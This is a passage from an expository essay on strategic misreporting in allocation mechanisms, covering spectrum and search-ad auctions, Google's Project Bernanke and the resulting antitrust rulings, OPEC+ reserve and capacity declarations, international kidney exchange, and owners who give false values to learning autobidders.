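The government bore most of the cost through higher payments, since the FCC would have bought largely the same stations anyway. Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, a plain-language summary of the research, says withholding may also have left less spectrum for wireless carriers. The 2025 article casts doubt on this. When the FCC tried to buy somewhat more spectrum than it finally bought, stations asked for $40.3 billion and carriers offered $19.7 billion, a gap that seems too wide for withholding to explain.

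Doraszelski and colleagues propose a rule to make withholding less profitable. The FCC's price formula gave more weight to stations that reached more people or were harder to fit onto a channel. Under the proposed rule, an owner could hold back a station only if it also held back all its stations with a higher weight. This would prevent it from withholding a lower-weight station to raise the price of a higher-weight one. In the simulations, the rule cut the extra payments from 13.5 to 3.9 percent for the smaller amount of spectrum and from 42.4 to 4.6 percent for the larger amount.

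### A more recent auction

The FCC's auction 110, held in 2021, used a clock format, in which firms say only how many blocks they want at the current price. They therefore cannot hide a code in bid amounts. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2021) noticed a sudden shift in demand around round 36. A block in a populous market uses up more of a firm's right to bid, so giving up one block in Los Angeles allowed a firm to raise its demand by several blocks in each of 90 smaller markets.

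The consultancy asks whether this was honest or strategic. A firm might have moved because Los Angeles had become too expensive, or it might have wanted the small markets all along and bid in Los Angeles to keep its eligibility without driving up prices in the small markets. Total demand in each market would look the same either way. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of similar auctions with and without hidden identities, so it is unclear how much hiding identities has reduced retaliation.

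## Advertising markets: bidders, agencies and the exchange operator

Search engines and websites sell much of their advertising space in automatic auctions that finish before the page has loaded. An advertiser can bid less than a click is worth to it, and an agency can do the same for the advertisers it represents. The company that runs the auction can also alter bids or prices without telling the participants. Google's own documents about this have become public.

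### Three advertisers and two slots

On a search engine, an advertiser bids an amount per click for a keyword and pays only when someone clicks its ad. In a generalized second-price auction, the highest bidder gets the top slot, the second-highest gets the second, and so on. Each pays the bid of the advertiser just below it. Google introduced this auction in February 2002. In 2005 it produced over 98 percent of the company's $6.14 billion in revenue, according to *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006).

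With a single slot, this is Vickrey's auction, and bidding honestly is safe. With two slots it may not be. Suppose three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2, the top slot gets 200 clicks an hour, and the second slot gets 199. If everyone bids honestly, advertiser 1 wins the top slot at $4 a click and gains

(10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200

If it bids $3 instead, it drops to the second slot, pays $2 a click and gains

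(10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592

By bidding below its true value, the advertiser loses one click an hour, and its bill falls from $800 to $398. If the second slot got only 100 clicks, the same bid would leave it with a surplus of $800, less than it would get by bidding honestly. To decide whether to underbid, an advertiser therefore has to guess its rivals' bids and how many clicks each slot will get.

Honest bidding is safe in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which extends Vickrey's rule to several items. Each advertiser pays the value that the others lose because it takes part. With advertiser 1 in the auction, advertiser 2 loses one click worth $4, and advertiser 3 loses the whole second slot, or 199 clicks worth $2 each. Advertiser 1 then pays $402 and gains $1,598, which is $6 more than it would gain in the second slot.

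Edelman and colleagues suggest that Google and Yahoo didn't switch to VCG partly because it is hard to explain to advertisers. VCG also brings in less money from the same bids, in this case $800 instead of $1,198.

But advertisers who have learned to shade will not keep bidding honestly. In the outcome that Edelman and colleagues consider best for advertisers, advertiser 2 bids $2.01 instead of $4, and advertiser 1 keeps the top slot for $402. Each advertiser pays what it would have paid under VCG. The search engine loses a third of the revenue that honest bids would have brought, but the slots still go to the advertisers who value them most. The calculation assumes that advertisers know each other's values and that their bids stabilize, but bids in the early search auctions did not stabilize.

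### Sawtooth bids at Overture

Overture, which Yahoo later bought, began selling keywords in 1997 with a first-price auction, in which advertisers pay their own bids. They could change these at any time, and many used software to do it. The software raised a bid by a cent whenever a rival outbid it. Once the price passed the advertiser's maximum, the software dropped the bid to just above that of the next competitor below. The rival's software then cut its bid to a cent more than that, and both bids began rising again.

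Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, examined every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets between June 2002 and June 2003. They found a sawtooth pattern for most keywords most of the time, in which bids rose slowly and then lost most of their value within a few minutes. The advertiser who valued the top slot most held it only about half the time, or less if more than two were competing for it. The value of a click is unlikely to change this way, so the pattern is good evidence that bids did not match values.

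The first-price auction also gave an advantage to advertisers who could change their bids quickly. Edelman and colleagues describe a case in which advertiser 1 uses a program that reacts immediately, while the others change their bids once a day. Advertiser 2 has no reason to compete for the top slot, because the program would immediately outbid it. The search engine earns about $2 per click, regardless of how much the top two advertisers value a click.

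It is less clear how much revenue strategic bidding cost Overture. Edelman and Ostrovsky used each advertiser's highest bid in a week as an estimate of what a click was worth to it, then calculated what Overture would have earned under VCG with honest bids. For the average keyword, this was 66 percent of actual revenue. For popular keywords, with an average of at least ten bidders, it was 107 percent, or 109 percent if every keyword had the same number of searches.

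They emphasize the popular keywords because the number of bidders was growing and many other keywords would come to resemble them. Their estimates are lower bounds, since an advertiser's highest bid may be below its value. Even so, the data don't show that Overture would have earned more overall from honest bidding.

Google and Yahoo had moved to second-price rules by 2005, when Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the rankings for ten keywords about every seven minutes for 12 days. On both sites, the top ad typically kept its place for 14 minutes. For "mesothelioma" on Yahoo, two websites alternated in the top slot all afternoon. For "arthritis" on Google, one site held the top slot for hours at a time and lost it for about seven minutes between runs, as if only one of the two advertisers had fast software.

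This evidence is weaker than the Overture data because it doesn't include bids. Edelman and Ostrovsky concede that a technical cause is possible. For example, a search engine could produce a similar pattern by briefly pausing an ad to make its budget last longer.

### One agency for two rivals

Many advertisers leave their bidding to a marketing agency, and an agency may have several clients who want the same keyword. Suppose one agency bids for advertisers 1 and 2 from the earlier example, and the second slot gets 100 clicks an hour. Advertiser 3 bids for itself and offers $2.

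| How advertiser 2 bids | Its bid | Advertiser 1 pays | Advertiser 2 pays | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | $4.00 | $800 | $200 | $1,000 |
| Strategically, for itself | $3.00 | $600 | $200 | $800 |
| Through the shared agency | $2.01 | $402 | $200 | $602 |

Advertiser 2 gets the second slot at $2 a click in every row, so its bid affects only what advertiser 1 pays. When it bids for itself, it has no reason to lower a rival's bill. It can also safely bid as much as $3, because if advertiser 1 gave up the top slot, advertiser 2 would be as well off there at $3 a click as in the second slot at $2. A shared agency cares about both clients' bills, so it lowers advertiser 2's bid to just above advertiser 3's. The two clients don't need to talk to each other or know that they share an agency.

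VCG does not prevent this manipulation. The same bid of $2.01 lowers advertiser 1's VCG payment from $600 to $401. A rule that is strategyproof for advertisers who bid separately can therefore still be manipulated by an agent who reports for two of them.

*Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) shows that a shared agency can reduce both revenue and efficiency under either auction rule. Efficiency falls if, for example, the agency withdraws one client's bid so that the other can get a lower slot very cheaply, and an outsider who values the space less moves up. This resembles demand reduction by a telecom firm that wants two licenses.

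Although the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction is known to be vulnerable to collusion, Decarolis and colleagues find that it yields more revenue and a more efficient allocation than the generalized second-price auction when an agency coordinates its clients' bids. One likely reason is that independent advertisers can keep bidding honestly under VCG, while in the generalized second-price auction those ranked above the agency's clients have reason to lower their bids too.

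The best measurement of the effect comes from Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021), in *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, who used data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. They grouped keywords into markets and measured how far a few agencies controlled the bidding in each. Other factors may affect both agencies' growth in a market and its prices, so they used changes in concentration caused by agency mergers and acquisitions. They estimate that the average increase in concentration from these deals reduced Google's revenue by about 11 percent.

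This is the closest field evidence on what happens when rivals share an agent, but it does not show how the agencies achieved the savings. A merged agency can coordinate its clients' bids, but it can also pool their data and use better bidding software, which might lower prices even if it treated each client separately. The search engine's loss is similar either way, but the difference matters to a regulator because coordinating bids is a form of collusion, while using better data and software is skilled bidding.

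### How Project Bernanke changed bids

Google is a shared agent for many competing advertisers. Its buying tool, Google Ads (formerly AdWords), bids on ad space across the web on their behalf. Many of these bids go to AdX, an exchange Google also owns, and many of the websites selling the space manage it with Google's ad server, DFP. AdX ran second-price auctions at the time of Project Bernanke.

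Google Ads sent AdX two bids, one from each of the top two bidders in its internal auction, so the lower bid could set the price the higher bidder paid.

Google launched Bernanke in November 2013. The clearest account is in Google's *Bidding Strategies & Auction Mechanisms* (2014), a set of internal slides that became a trial exhibit. The program raised the first bid and lowered the second, while keeping Google's overall margin the same. A simplified example with two websites, ignoring fees, shows how this could work:

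1. On website A, Google Ads has advertisers offering $10 and $8, and the best outside buyer offers $5. The price would normally be $8. Google Ads lowers its second bid to below $5, so the price falls to $5. It still charges its advertiser $8 and has $3 left over.
2. On website B, the best Google Ads advertiser offers $6 and an outside buyer offers $7. The outside buyer would normally win and pay $6. Google Ads raises its first bid to $8, wins, and pays $7. It charges its advertiser $6 and uses $1 of the money from website A to cover the difference.

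| | Without Bernanke | With Bernanke |
|---|---|---|
| Website A receives | $8 | $5 |
| Website B receives | $6 | $7 |
| Winner on website B | Outside buyer | Google Ads |

In the first step, Google Ads lowers a bid, as the agency did with advertiser 2's, but the advertiser doesn't get the savings. Google Ads uses them to win auctions that it would otherwise lose to outside buyers. The advertisers in this example reported their values honestly, and their agent changed the reports.

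The slides suggest that lowering the second bid could have a large effect. Even after the launch, Google's own second bid set the price in 34 percent of the auctions that Google Ads won. A competing buyer set it in only 16 percent, and the minimum price set it in the remaining 50 percent.

According to Google's figures, most websites earned more. Payments to publishers and the number of ads sold both rose by 8.8 percent, so the average price per ad hardly changed. The *Wall Street Journal* earned 21 percent more, although each ad sold for 7 percent less on average. ESPN earned 16 percent more, although its prices fell by 15 percent. Of 29 publishers that Google considered sensitive, only one lost revenue, about 2 percent. However, an earlier launch on mobile devices had reduced publishers' revenue by 2.3 percent and prices by 10.5 percent, and NBC complained.

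These are Google's own numbers, and they don't show what publishers would have earned if outside buyers had won more auctions and competing exchanges had grown. But they are evidence against the claim that Bernanke simply took money from every website. Outside buyers who lost auctions to the raised bids have a stronger claim to have been harmed.

Publishers could not work this out at the time. When the project became public, one commentator quoted in AdExchanger's *What Pubs And Ad Tech Really Think Of Google's Project Bernanke* said that whether it helped or hurt publishers would depend on the mechanics.

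The lawsuits allege more than the slides show. The Justice Department's complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Google manipulates its fees to keep more high value impressions*, alleges that Google took a smaller cut from websites that might leave for a competitor and a larger one from those unlikely to. A later part of the complaint, in HackerNoon's *Google Manipulates Google Ads’ Bidding Strategy to Block Publisher Partnerships with Rivals*, alleges that Google adjusted Bernanke to keep publishers from working with competing exchanges. A group of states also alleges that Bernanke used information from publishers' ad servers to help Google's buying tools, according to AdExchanger's *More Details Revealed On Project Bernanke And Jedi Blue*. These are accusations by parties to a lawsuit, and while the slides confirm how Bernanke changed the bids, they don't confirm that Google meant to trap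 publishers.

### Minimum prices based on past bids

Honest bidding in a second-price auction can also stop being the best strategy if the exchange uses a buyer's past bids to set the reserve price, the minimum at which a website will sell. Suppose a buyer values an ad slot at $10, the next-highest bid is $4, and the reserve is $3. The buyer bids $10 and pays $4. If the exchange learns from earlier auctions that this buyer usually bids around $10, it can set the reserve at $9, and the buyer pays $9. Each auction still follows the second-price rule, but honest bids now raise the price the buyer pays in later auctions, so the buyer would do better to shade its bids, meaning to bid less than the slot is worth to it.

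Google called its program for adjusting these minimum prices reserve price optimization. The states suing Google allege that it based the minimums on buyers' past bids without telling the buyers. According to the lawsuit passage in AdTech Explained's *Google's Project Bernanke Explained*, Google led advertisers and publishers to believe until September 2019 that AdX was a second-price auction.

The 2014 slides support part of this. They list reserve price optimization and "dynamic floors" among the ways AdX was moving toward first-price auctions. Google's staff therefore understood that these changes would make buyers pay closer to their full bids. The list does not show when Google introduced each change or what it told buyers.

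The slides also include a simulation of a full switch to first prices, which shows how much depends on whether buyers notice and respond:

| Who lowers their bids | Change in AdX revenue |
|---|---|
| Nobody | +114% |
| Google Ads, to 60 percent of the old level | +62% |
| Google Ads to 60 percent, other buyers to 70 percent | +30% |
| Google Ads to 60 percent, other buyers to 40 percent | −3% |

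In the simulation, Google Ads' own advertisers see their return on spending fall by 40 percent if nobody responds to the rule change. The simulated change is open, but the same logic applies to a hidden one. An exchange gains most from such a change while buyers still bid as if the old rule applied.

### What the courts have decided

In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. She found that Google held more than 90 percent of the ad server market, illegally tied its server to its exchange, AdX, and could keep charging a 20 percent fee on AdX while other exchanges cut theirs (Tech Policy Press, *Key excerpts judge rules Google monopolized digital advertising tech*).

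*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that the ruling also criticized several auction rules. "First look" gave AdX the chance to buy space before other exchanges, and "last look" let it see the best competing bid before bidding. "Unified pricing rules" stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for other buyers. These findings establish that Google broke the law, but they don't prove each allegation about Bernanke or reserve prices.

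On September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema refused to break up Google. The Justice Department had wanted Google to sell its ad exchange, AdX, but TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports that the judge called a sale "neither realistic nor needed". Google must instead give competing ad servers AdX's bids in real time and let publishers set different minimum prices for different bidders. The order also bans first look and last look for display ads on the open web. Google Ads may not favor AdX unless doing so serves the advertiser's goals. The obligations last six years, though the government wanted 15, and a court-appointed monitor will check compliance.

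Google had offered several of these changes itself. In *Our remedies proposal in the DOJ ad tech case*, it argued that its offer fully addressed the court's findings and that the government's demands went well beyond them. It also said it had phased out first look and last look years earlier.

*DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge also refused the government's request to make Google publish the code in DFP that decides which ad wins. This refusal is a less prominent part of the decision, but it may matter more to anyone worried about hidden auction rules. A slide that the Department of Justice used in court shows reserve price optimization as part of choosing the winning ad. Publishers will see more of the bids, but they still won't be able to read the rule that chooses between them.

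In a separate case in New York, Judge Kevin Castel ruled on September 30, 2026 that publishers could seek more than $3.2 billion in damages from Google over its conduct on AdX. About $1.7 billion of this is for a class of some 5,000 publishers, and the rest is for USA Today and the *Daily Mail*, according to Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026). A jury has yet to decide these claims. Google pointed out that the ruling also dismissed some publishers' claims, and said it would fight the others in court.

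Neither case is over. The Justice Department left open the possibility of appealing the refusal to break up Google. In late October, the publishers asked Castel not to let Google pause the New York trial while it appeals, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

### Values that nobody observes

As with spectrum licenses, researchers can see the bids but almost never the values behind them. Edelman and Ostrovsky used the highest weekly bid as a stand-in for value. Borgers, Cox and colleagues, in *Equilibrium bids in sponsored search auctions*, inferred values from Overture bids by assuming that every advertiser was already making its best response to the others. That method can estimate how much advertisers shade their bids, but it can't test whether they bid strategically, because it assumes that they do.

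Other evidence does not depend on knowing advertisers' values, because it comes from patterns that honest bids would rarely produce. *Empirical Price Modeling for Sponsored Search* (Gabbard, Kulesza and colleagues, 2007) looked for "jamming", in which an advertiser bids just below the one above it to make that rival pay more. Jamming was much more common than in simulated auctions with randomly drawn bids. The sawtooth pattern at Overture is evidence of the same kind. Decarolis and Rovigatti did not need advertisers' values either, because they measured Google's revenue.

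Automation makes bids less informative, because an advertiser that uses an autobidder can misstate its goal or budget instead of its bid. Under Bernanke, Google Ads also changed its advertisers' bids before they reached AdX. A researcher with a complete log of the exchange's auctions would have seen a low second bid and could easily have blamed the advertiser for shading it.

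## National reporting: what governments declare when quotas depend on it

Oil producers declare their reserves and capacity to a group that sets their quotas, and some countries match their kidney patients jointly. An oil producer can gain by overstating its reserves or capacity, and a country in a joint kidney match can gain by leaving out some of its patient-donor pairs. Google's auction slides became public because a court could make the company hand them over, but no court can make a government open its oil fields or its list of kidney patients to another country.

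### 237 billion barrels in five years

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) supports the oil price by limiting how much its members produce. In the 1980s, a member's quota depended partly on its reserves, the oil it could still expect to recover, and each government declared its own figure. Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* lists five sudden increases:

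| Country | Year | Increase in declared reserves (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 26 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1986 | 64 |
| Iran | 1986 | 34 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 28 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 85 |

These total 237 billion barrels. *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991*, which uses US government statistics, dates Kuwait's increase to 1985 and puts Saudi Arabia's at 88 billion barrels in 1990. It shows Iraq's reserves rising from 47 to 100 billion barrels in 1988, nearly twice the increase in the table. Compilers may have recorded the same announcement in different years, but that doesn't explain the difference in the size of Iraq's increase.

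The usual explanation is that governments wanted larger quotas. They had found no major new fields, and the oil price was falling, which normally reduces the amount of oil worth recovering. The quota rule also explains why the increases came so close together. Once one member raised its figure, the others stood to lose part of their share unless they did the same.

The rival explanation is that the earlier figures were too low. The foreign companies that ran many of these fields before governments took them over in the 1970s may have estimated cautiously. One reserve figure was revised in 1988 although nothing had changed in the reservoir that year, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Better Understanding Urged For Rapidly Depleting Reserves* says nobody really knows whether the new number was too high or the old one too low.

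Both explanations can be true. A government that had long known its figure was too low would have had little reason to correct it until quotas depended on it. The rule would then explain the timing of the increase, but the government could still have reported the new figure honestly.

A change of definition could also produce a jump in declared reserves. Oil & Gas Journal's *Just how much oil does the Middle East really have* reports that Kuwait declared 65 billion barrels in 1980, when it had already produced about 20 billion. Switching from counting the oil left to counting all the oil it had ever found would explain most of Kuwait's 26 billion barrel increase. Outsiders can't check whether it did this, because the field data are effectively state secrets.

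Before Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, sold shares in 2019, outside firms, including the American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton, audited its reserves. The Saudi government then announced a figure slightly above its earlier one. This is fairly good evidence that the Saudi total wasn't invented, although a company about to sell shares also has a reason to report a high number. The audit doesn't show what Saudi officials believed in 1988, when recovery methods were worse.

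Many governments were not measuring their reserves carefully in any case. In 1996, 43 countries reported exactly the same reserves as the year before, which is implausible for a country that pumps oil all year. *OPEC's reserves reflect politics* (Tippee, 2010) suggests that quotas influenced what members reported. Quotas mattered little from 2002 to 2008, when the market needed nearly all the oil OPEC could produce, but members seemed to start competing over reserves again after the recession brought production limits back.

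### Asking consultants to measure capacity

OPEC now sets production policy with Russia and other allies, as OPEC+. In November 2025, the group agreed to base its 2027 targets on an outside assessment of what each member can produce. Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) defines this capacity as the average daily output a country could reach within 90 days and sustain for a full year, including planned maintenance. The consultants making the assessment were to finish by September 2026 and repeat it every year.

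Capacity is easier to test than reserves, since a country can be asked to produce what it says it can. But OPEC+ had limited its members' output for more than five years, so few had recently shown how much they could produce. *OPEC+ Members to Undergo Annual Oil Capacity Audit Under New Plan* (Lawler, Ghaddar and Astakhova, 2025) reports that 12 of the 18 members with quotas were producing less than their targets allowed in October 2025.

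The group planned to have DeGolyer and MacNaughton assess the capacity of 19 of its 22 members. Russia, Iran and Venezuela, all under US sanctions, objected to an American firm. A different firm would assess Russia and Venezuela, while Iran's capacity would be set at its average output from August to October 2026. Iran could raise that average by pumping more for three months, but the war the United States has since fought against Iran could also push the average far below the country's normal capacity.

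The consultants also use data from countries, which are due to prepare it for the 2028 assessment in January and February 2027. A member could therefore still influence the result through the data it sends, though it would have to mislead specialists who can compare its figures with other sources.

### Iraq's numbers

Iraq has fought the assessment hardest. The preliminary result put its capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, but its oil minister wrote to OPEC that the country could reach 5.2 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million* (2026). IranOilGas Network's *Iraq formally asks OPEC for 6 Mln bpd quota* reports that Iraq had earlier asked for a baseline of 6 million.

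The International Energy Agency, which advises oil-importing countries, estimates Iraq's capacity at 4.87 million barrels per day (Scott, 2026, *900,000 Bpd Data Gap Undermines Iraq's Push For A Bigger OPEC+ Production*). This is almost the same as the consultants' estimate.

| | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Iraq's output target, October 2026 | 4.43 |
| October output, from OPEC's outside sources | 4.49 |
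| October output, as Iraq reported it | nearly 4.9 |
| Capacity, International Energy Agency | 4.87 |
| Capacity, OPEC+ consultants | 4.9 |
| Capacity, as Iraq claims | 5.2 |
| Baseline Iraq asked for | 6.0 |

Suppose the group sets every target at 90 percent of capacity. Iraq's target would be 4.41 million barrels a day using the consultants' capacity figure of 4.9 million, and 4.68 million using its own figure of 5.2 million. At $70 a barrel, the difference would bring in nearly $7 billion a year. If the group kept its total fixed, other members would have to produce that much less.

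The output figures are odder, because Iraq itself reported exceeding its October target by more than 400,000 barrels a day. A member that only wanted to look compliant would report less than it pumped. A high figure makes sense if Iraq cares more about its future baseline, because it is hard to argue for a capacity of 5.2 million barrels a day while producing 4.5 million. Iraq may also be reporting what its meters show. OPEC has long relied on outside sources for output because of past disputes over members' own figures.

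Iraq's public case for a higher quota rests partly on need. In Reuters' *Iraq seeks higher OPEC oil production quota* (2026), the oil minister says the country must develop its infrastructure and asks for special consideration. The new assessment measures only capacity, so a member that thinks it deserves a higher quota for another reason is tempted to overstate its capacity. Similarly, heart doctors may use a balloon pump to raise a patient's transplant priority when they think the rule is unfair.

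On November 29, 2026, the group put off using the results. *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the official statement, in which members "endorse" the assessment as a reference for their 2027 baselines. It also says that some members asked for more talks with the consultants, to end by March 2027. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) report in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* that Iraq held up the assessment and that Kazakhstan also disputes its own result as too low. The group is now due to decide on June 6, 2027, or earlier if the market allows.

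So members have accepted the method but not the numbers. *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather* (Johnston, 2026) calls the estimate Iraq wants unreasonably high. That fits the two outside estimates, but a 6 percent difference could also be an honest disagreement about how quickly Iraq can bring new wells into use.

The consultants have no power over a member that leaves. Angola left OPEC after getting a lower target than it wanted, and the United Arab Emirates left in May 2026. The day after the November meeting, Reuters reported that Iraq was considering suspending its membership, according to Al-Monitor's *Iraq leans toward OPEC suspension after capacity review dispute* (2026). Sky News Arabia's *بغداد توضح موقفها من أوبك بعد تباين بشأن تقييم الإنتاج* (2026) reports that Iraq's oil ministry denied this.

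### Kidney exchange between countries

A small country may have too few patient-donor pairs to find kidneys for its hardest-to-match patients, so some countries match their pairs together. Austria and the Czech Republic have used a merged pool, in which all pairs enter the same match. Spain, Italy and Portugal look for matches at home first and send the remaining pairs to a joint match.

Under the second arrangement, countries openly match their easy pairs at home, so nobody is misreporting. This can still reduce the number of transplants, because one domestic swap can use up two pairs that could each have swapped with a pair abroad. Governments have practical and political reasons to accept this. A domestic swap avoids flying the kidney and follows one set of medical and legal rules, and a health ministry answers to its own patients.

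A merged pool produces more transplants but may favor one country for years. Klimentova, Viana and colleagues, in *Fairness models for multi-agent kidney exchange programmes* (2021), studied how to balance the gains over time. In the version that Benedek, Biró and colleagues use in *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes* (2022), a credit scheme works like this:

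1. The clearinghouse calculates each country's fair share of the transplants possible in this round.
2. It adds the country's credit from earlier rounds, which gives a target.
3. Among the allocations with the largest total, it picks one as close as possible to all the targets.
4. The target minus the number of transplants the country got becomes its credit for the next round.

Here is a made-up example with two countries and ten transplants in each round:

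| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: fair share | 5 | 5 |
| Round 1: transplants | 6 | 4 |
| Credit carried over | −1 | +1 |
| Round 2: fair share | 6 | 4 |
| Round 2: target | 5 | 5 |
| Round 2: transplants | 5 | 5 |

In round 2, the clearinghouse could also have given A six transplants and B four, matching that round's fair shares, but the credits lead it to choose the other allocation. Over both rounds, A gets 11 and B gets 9, which equal their total fair shares. The scheme loses no transplants because it only chooses among allocations with the largest total.

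### Whether credits discourage hiding pairs

One way to define a country's fair share is the Shapley value, which is the number of transplants the country adds when it joins the pool, averaged over all the orders in which the countries could join. With this definition, the credit scheme does more than even out luck.

The line of seven pairs from the theory section shows why. Country A owns pairs 2, 3, 4 and 7, country B owns 1, 5 and 6, and each pair can swap only with its neighbors. If both countries report all their pairs, A adds two transplants when it joins first and four when it joins second, so its fair share is three. B's is also three. The clearinghouse can meet both targets, so it carries over no credit.

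If A hides pairs 2 and 3, it ends up with four transplants instead of three, as in the original proof. But its remaining pairs add nothing when it joins first and two transplants when it joins second, so its fair share falls to one. The match gives it two, so it starts the next round with a credit of −1, and making up that deficit cancels its gain.

The same reasoning works for any number of countries. Suppose a country hides pairs that can produce h transplants at home. If it reported them, the clearinghouse could always run those same exchanges, so the country would add at least h more transplants to the pool no matter when it joined. Hiding the pairs therefore lowers its Shapley value by at least h, which is all it gains at home.

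This holds only if the country repays its debt. The clearinghouse can collect only when some allocation that maximizes total transplants gives the country fewer than its fair share, and a country deep in debt can leave. The argument also treats each round separately, whereas a real country could hold back an easy-to-match pair for a later patient.

Benedek and colleagues simulated joint pools of up to fifteen countries, using two-way swaps. Their method minimizes the largest gap between a country's target and its transplants, then the second-largest, the third-largest and so on. This made the pool up to about 50% more balanced than an earlier method that minimized only the largest gap. The simulated countries report all their pairs, so the results concern fairness between honest countries and don't test whether credits deter countries from hiding pairs.

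*Game theoretical analysis of Kidney Exchange Programs* models a game in which each country first picks its domestic swaps and a joint body then arranges as many cross-border swaps as it can. Countries acting in their own interest can still reach the largest possible number of transplants. In the line of seven, A can swap 3 with 4 and B can swap 5 with 6, which leaves 1 and 2 for a cross-border swap. That makes six transplants, the maximum, and neither country can gain by changing its own domestic swaps. But to coordinate on this outcome, the countries would have to know about each other's pairs.

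These results all come from models, and no published study seems to have shown a country secretly withholding pairs from a joint pool. Researchers who studied thousands of US transplants found signs that hospitals withheld pairs, but cross-border exchange has produced far too few transplants for a similar test.

### How governments differ from hospitals and firms

Joint pools and OPEC+ have few members, and some are very large. A country with a large national program can match many of its easy pairs at home. The earlier result, that a large pool loses very few transplants by guaranteeing each participant the transplants it could arrange alone, may therefore not apply to it. In OPEC+, one large member alone delayed the use of everyone's results.

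Governments also expect to deal with each other for decades, which makes credits possible. It also means that errors in the yearly capacity assessment can be corrected later, since the other members may see a country with an inflated baseline miss its target. But a country that expects today's baseline to be the starting point for later talks has more reason to fight over it than a firm bidding in a single auction.

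A government may also have good reasons to withhold information. Data on its oil fields could help a hostile state or a rival seller, and a country under US sanctions has an obvious reason to keep an American firm out of its fields. In kidney exchange, a program may leave out a pair because the patient refused to have their health records sent abroad, and its partners would have trouble telling that pair from one the program kept for a swap at home.

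## Models of delegated bidding: what an organization tells its own software

Delegated bidding involves two reports. The organization first tells its agent what it wants, for example by entering the value of a click, a budget or a target cost per sale. The agent then sends bids to the clearinghouse. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) notes that the vast majority of online advertisers now use autobidders.

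A rule can be strategyproof for bids and still reward an organization for giving its own agent false instructions. Many agents adjust their bids as they learn what works, and so do their rivals' agents, so a false instruction can change how the rivals' agents bid in later auctions. If the agent only passed on the value it was given, a strategyproof rule would still give the organization no reason to lie.

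### Two firms with learning agents

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied owners who each enter a value into a program that then bids for them in a long series of auctions. In one of their examples, scaled here to cents, two firms compete in second-price auctions for an ad slot worth 40 cents to firm 1 and 50 cents to firm 2. Firm 1 always loses if it tells its agent the slot's true value.

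Suppose firm 1 tells its agent that the slot is worth $1. The auctions then go as follows:

1. Each agent starts by trying every bid up to its declared value about equally often. It then shifts toward the bids that would have earned the most so far.
2. Firm 1's agent soon learns to bid more than 50 cents every time, because such bids always win and every win looks profitable at a declared value of $1.
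3. Firm 2's agent may not bid above 50 cents, so from then on it loses whatever it bids. A bid of 5 cents earns the same as a bid of 50 cents, and the agent goes on using the whole range.
4. Firm 1 pays whatever firm 2's agent happens to bid, which averages about 27 cents. It gains about 13 cents per auction.

Firm 2 would gain nothing by exaggerating even more to win the slot back, because the winner pays at least half of what the loser declared. Here that half would be 50 cents, which is all the slot is worth to firm 2. So the slot stays with the firm that values it less, and the seller gets 27 cents instead of the 40 that honest bids would have brought in.

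In a first-price auction, the same misreport loses money. The winning agent pays its own bid, so it keeps trying lower ones. When it bids too low, the other agent wins and learns to bid more. The price ends up close to the lower of the two declared values, which is what honest bidders would pay in a second-price auction. Because the agents lower the bids themselves, owners can safely tell them their true values.

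| Firm 1's gain per auction | Declares 40 cents | Declares $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 0 | about 13 cents |
| First-price auction | 0 | about −10 cents |

This reverses the usual advice about which auction is safe for honest bidders, but it depends on several assumptions. The same two bidders compete for the same kind of item every time, and their values never change. After each auction, an agent can work out what every other bid would have earned. The second-price theorem covers one learning method, multiplicative weights, although simulations with another gave similar results. The first-price theorem covers a broader class of methods that rarely repeat bids that have done poorly, but it assumes that the pattern of bids eventually settles down. Kolumbus and Nisan also expect the seller to lose less when there are many advertisers with varying values.

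With two ad slots to sell, honesty is no longer the best policy in the first-price auction either. In the paper's example, both firms value a click at $1 and the top slot gets twice as many clicks as the other. One firm does best by declaring as high a value as possible, and the other by declaring about 54 cents. Together they keep 89 percent of the total value and the seller gets 11 percent, compared with the 31 percent it would get if both were honest. Each firm would rather be the one that exaggerates, but if both do it, both lose money.

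### Why a false instruction can pay

An agent finds a good response to what its rivals are doing, but its owner can also consider how the rivals would respond to a more aggressive agent. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), two firms let their agents decide how much to produce. With the paper's numbers scaled up, the market price in dollars is 60 minus the total number of units produced, and each unit costs either firm $30 to make.

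| Costs the firms declare to their agents | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both declare $30 | $100 | $100 |
| Firm 1 declares $22.50, firm 2 declares $30 | $112.50 | $56.25 |
| Both declare $24 | $72 | $72 |

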